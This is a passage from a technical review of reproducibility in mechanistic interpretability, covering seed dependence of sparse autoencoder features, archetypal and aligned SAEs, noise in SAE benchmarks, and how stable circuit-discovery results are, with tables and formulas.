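|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
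| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

With about 60 active features, the more stable types of SAE explain less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more stable in their settings. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

Training many SAEs to find the unstable features takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a screen that takes less, because it predicts stability from six statistics of a single SAE. With k = 64 and a billion training tokens, the screen ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time.

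### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to reduce seed dependence. These SAEs group the activations into clusters and restrict each dictionary direction to a weighted average of the cluster centers, with at most a small deviation. Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between runs.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trace this agreement to the starting point. Every archetypal SAE started with the same cluster centers as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs started with different random dictionaries. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start far apart move closer together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

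They tested the explanation by starting an ordinary SAE from the cluster centers. The table gives the average cosine distance between paired directions from two runs (lower means closer agreement) and the share of variance explained (R²).

| SAE | Distance, image model | R², image model | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
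| Archetypal, start from cluster centers | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, start from cluster centers | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed better between runs than the archetypal one and gave better reconstructions. In another experiment, on Pythia-160m, archetypal SAEs started from different random dictionaries about 0.88 apart. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs, so the archetypal restriction slowed the runs' convergence.

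Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measure. If activations lie far from zero, all the cluster centers point in roughly the same direction, so they have high cosines with each other. The average cosine between different centers on Pythia-160m was 0.362, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. The published code for archetypal SAEs did not subtract the mean, although the paper described a preprocessing step that would have.

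The tests cover only photographs of rabbits and one layer of Pythia-160m, with no search over settings. The restriction might still help in other cases, but the published agreement is not evidence that it does.

Starting SAEs from the same seed can mislead in other studies as well. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google's Gemma Scope SAEs all shared a seed, which probably helped another team match features between layers. A shared SAE seed may also create agreement between retrained models, which is one possible reason McCann's dictionaries matched.

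### Other remedies

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a remedy of their own, based on the relation between a feature's encoder vector e and decoder vector v. Suppose that the activation is exactly v and only this feature is active. Ignoring constant terms, the SAE measures an activity of e·v and reconstructs (e·v)·v, which is correct only if

e·v = 1.

Ordinary training leaves this product free, and in many features it is close to zero. Aligned training builds the condition into the encoder.

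On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, aligned SAEs trained with different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary SAEs were. The method also nearly eliminated dead features, which made up about 20 percent of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. This may explain part of the gain in agreement, because a dead feature receives little training that could move it toward a counterpart in another run.

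In the work on the 96 GPT-2 SAEs, researchers instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Because the source SAEs had different starting weights, this method selects for real convergence. But it requires training several SAEs to get one, and the further training made some of the selected features less reproducible again.

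### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can have nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its match in a sparse autoencoder trained with a different seed. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers.

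Let δ be the change in the model's output after ablating the original feature, and δ′ the change after ablating its match. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose ablation changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A match is strong if both the decoder and encoder cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

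| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No weak match passed in these settings, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random. A strong match is therefore necessary to pass here but not sufficient, and counts of shared features based on a cosine of 0.7 can overstate how many have the same effect.

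A formula for the error at the edited layer, before later layers process the change, helps explain why. It is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two features' activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching activity, this is 0.51, twice the limit. To reach 0.25, the product cρ must be at least 0.87. Predicting the final result from this error was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers can use it as a cheap screen.

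Li fitted weighted sums of all the features in the other SAE, but at most 11 of the weak pairs in any setting then passed. A reproducible subspace therefore doesn't guarantee that features are active at the same times, because two SAEs may use directions from the same subspace but each has its own rules for when those directions are active. The subspace results come from GPT-2 and Li's from image models, so a direct test would apply both measurements to the same SAEs.

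### Noise in SAE benchmarks

Researchers choose between types of SAE by their benchmark scores, which have random variation of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard collection, five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Only the benchmark's seed changed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

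2.78·√2·s = 3.93·s

before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of text from five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
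| Removing a misleading cue by ablating 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Damaging one chosen probe by ablating 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last difference is almost as large as the score itself. Some versions of the two ablation tests also gave lower scores as SAE training continued, so repeating those versions more times would not make them good measures of quality.

Chanin then trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On several of the other 27 measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Chance alone would produce this result three-eighths of the time. A benchmark comparison therefore requires repeated SAE training as well as repeated evaluation, for the same reason that a comparison of retrained models requires repeated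 tool runs.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit search estimates how much each connection between components matters, averages these estimates over a set of prompts and keeps the most important connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the result varies on fixed models.

Some of the variation is real, because a connection's effect differs between prompts. When connections in GPT-2 small were patched one at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its average. Most searches save time by estimating these effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of the estimates was often larger than their average.

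Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was 0.790 when they used new datasets of the same general kind and 0.799 when they reworded the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

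That threshold is strict for small circuits. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75, so replacing one connection is enough to miss the threshold. The overlap measure also gives a borderline connection as much weight as an essential one.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the Mary-and-John task, using an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights, one combination of settings produced a circuit that overlapped by only 0.071 with the median circuit across settings. But the circuits for that task gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts, so this example shows disagreement among poor explanations. On the subject-verb agreement task, the overlap was always above 0.5.

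### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to this variation with a procedure that leaves out components the search selects inconsistently. It works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Include a component if there is strong evidence that the search selects it with probability above a threshold τ, and exclude it if there is equally strong evidence that the search rejects it that often.
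4. Otherwise, abstain and leave the component out of the circuit.

The procedure comes with a guarantee against changes to the dataset. Suppose someone edits r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the edits make no difference. They can therefore change the probability of selecting a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps a majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, or

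r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the team's usual settings for image models, this allows one edit. Larger prompt datasets for GPT-2 allowed up to 59 edits. By this argument, the component's probability stays above 50 percent but may fall below τ. For example, one edit could lower it from 96 to 56 percent, and a rerun would then abstain.

Anani and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images. The average overlap between the circuits was 0.973. This is not comparable to the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, because all 40 runs started from the same images and differed only in their random deletions. With 1,000 repetitions, a component's estimated probability near 95 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so changing the seed can move few components across the threshold. The high overlap shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough,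 but it doesn't show that another set of images or another trained model would give the same circuit.

The certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate. On ordinary photographs, they classified 95 percent of images correctly using about 34 percent of the channels, while circuits from the original search classified 83 percent correctly using 70 percent. However, the team tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles, so the higher accuracy does not show that the circuits can distinguish one class from another.

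### Choices that analysts make

An analyst who fixes the seed must still choose the tool's other settings. *Explanation Multiplicity*, the August 2026 study in which pairs of analyses disagreed nearly three quarters of the time, covers 15,840 combinations of settings for the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2 small. Every option came from a published implementation. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit under the study's rules. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that named its most important layers and its size, like one a company might file with a regulator.

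The most common statement, with 41 percent of the total, attributed the behavior to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28 percent, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. These statements conflict, but both could come from the same ranking of the connections. If the few strongest connections are in late layers and many weaker ones are in early layers, a short list from the top of the ranking would contain mostly late connections, and a long list would contain mostly early ones.

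Circuit size also affects the raw overlap. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 200 has an overlap of 5 percent. When the study compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell from 73 to 27 percent. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the searches found some consistent structure.

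The seed, which selected the prompts, explained almost none of the disagreement. Disagreement fell only from 73.2 to 73.1 percent among analyses with the same seed, but to 59.4 percent among analyses that used the same measure of circuit quality. The study covers one task on one small model, but it shows that a tool can look reliable across seeds even when its conclusion depends on the settings. Researchers comparing retrained models can fix the settings in advance, then repeat the whole comparison under a few defensible alternatives.
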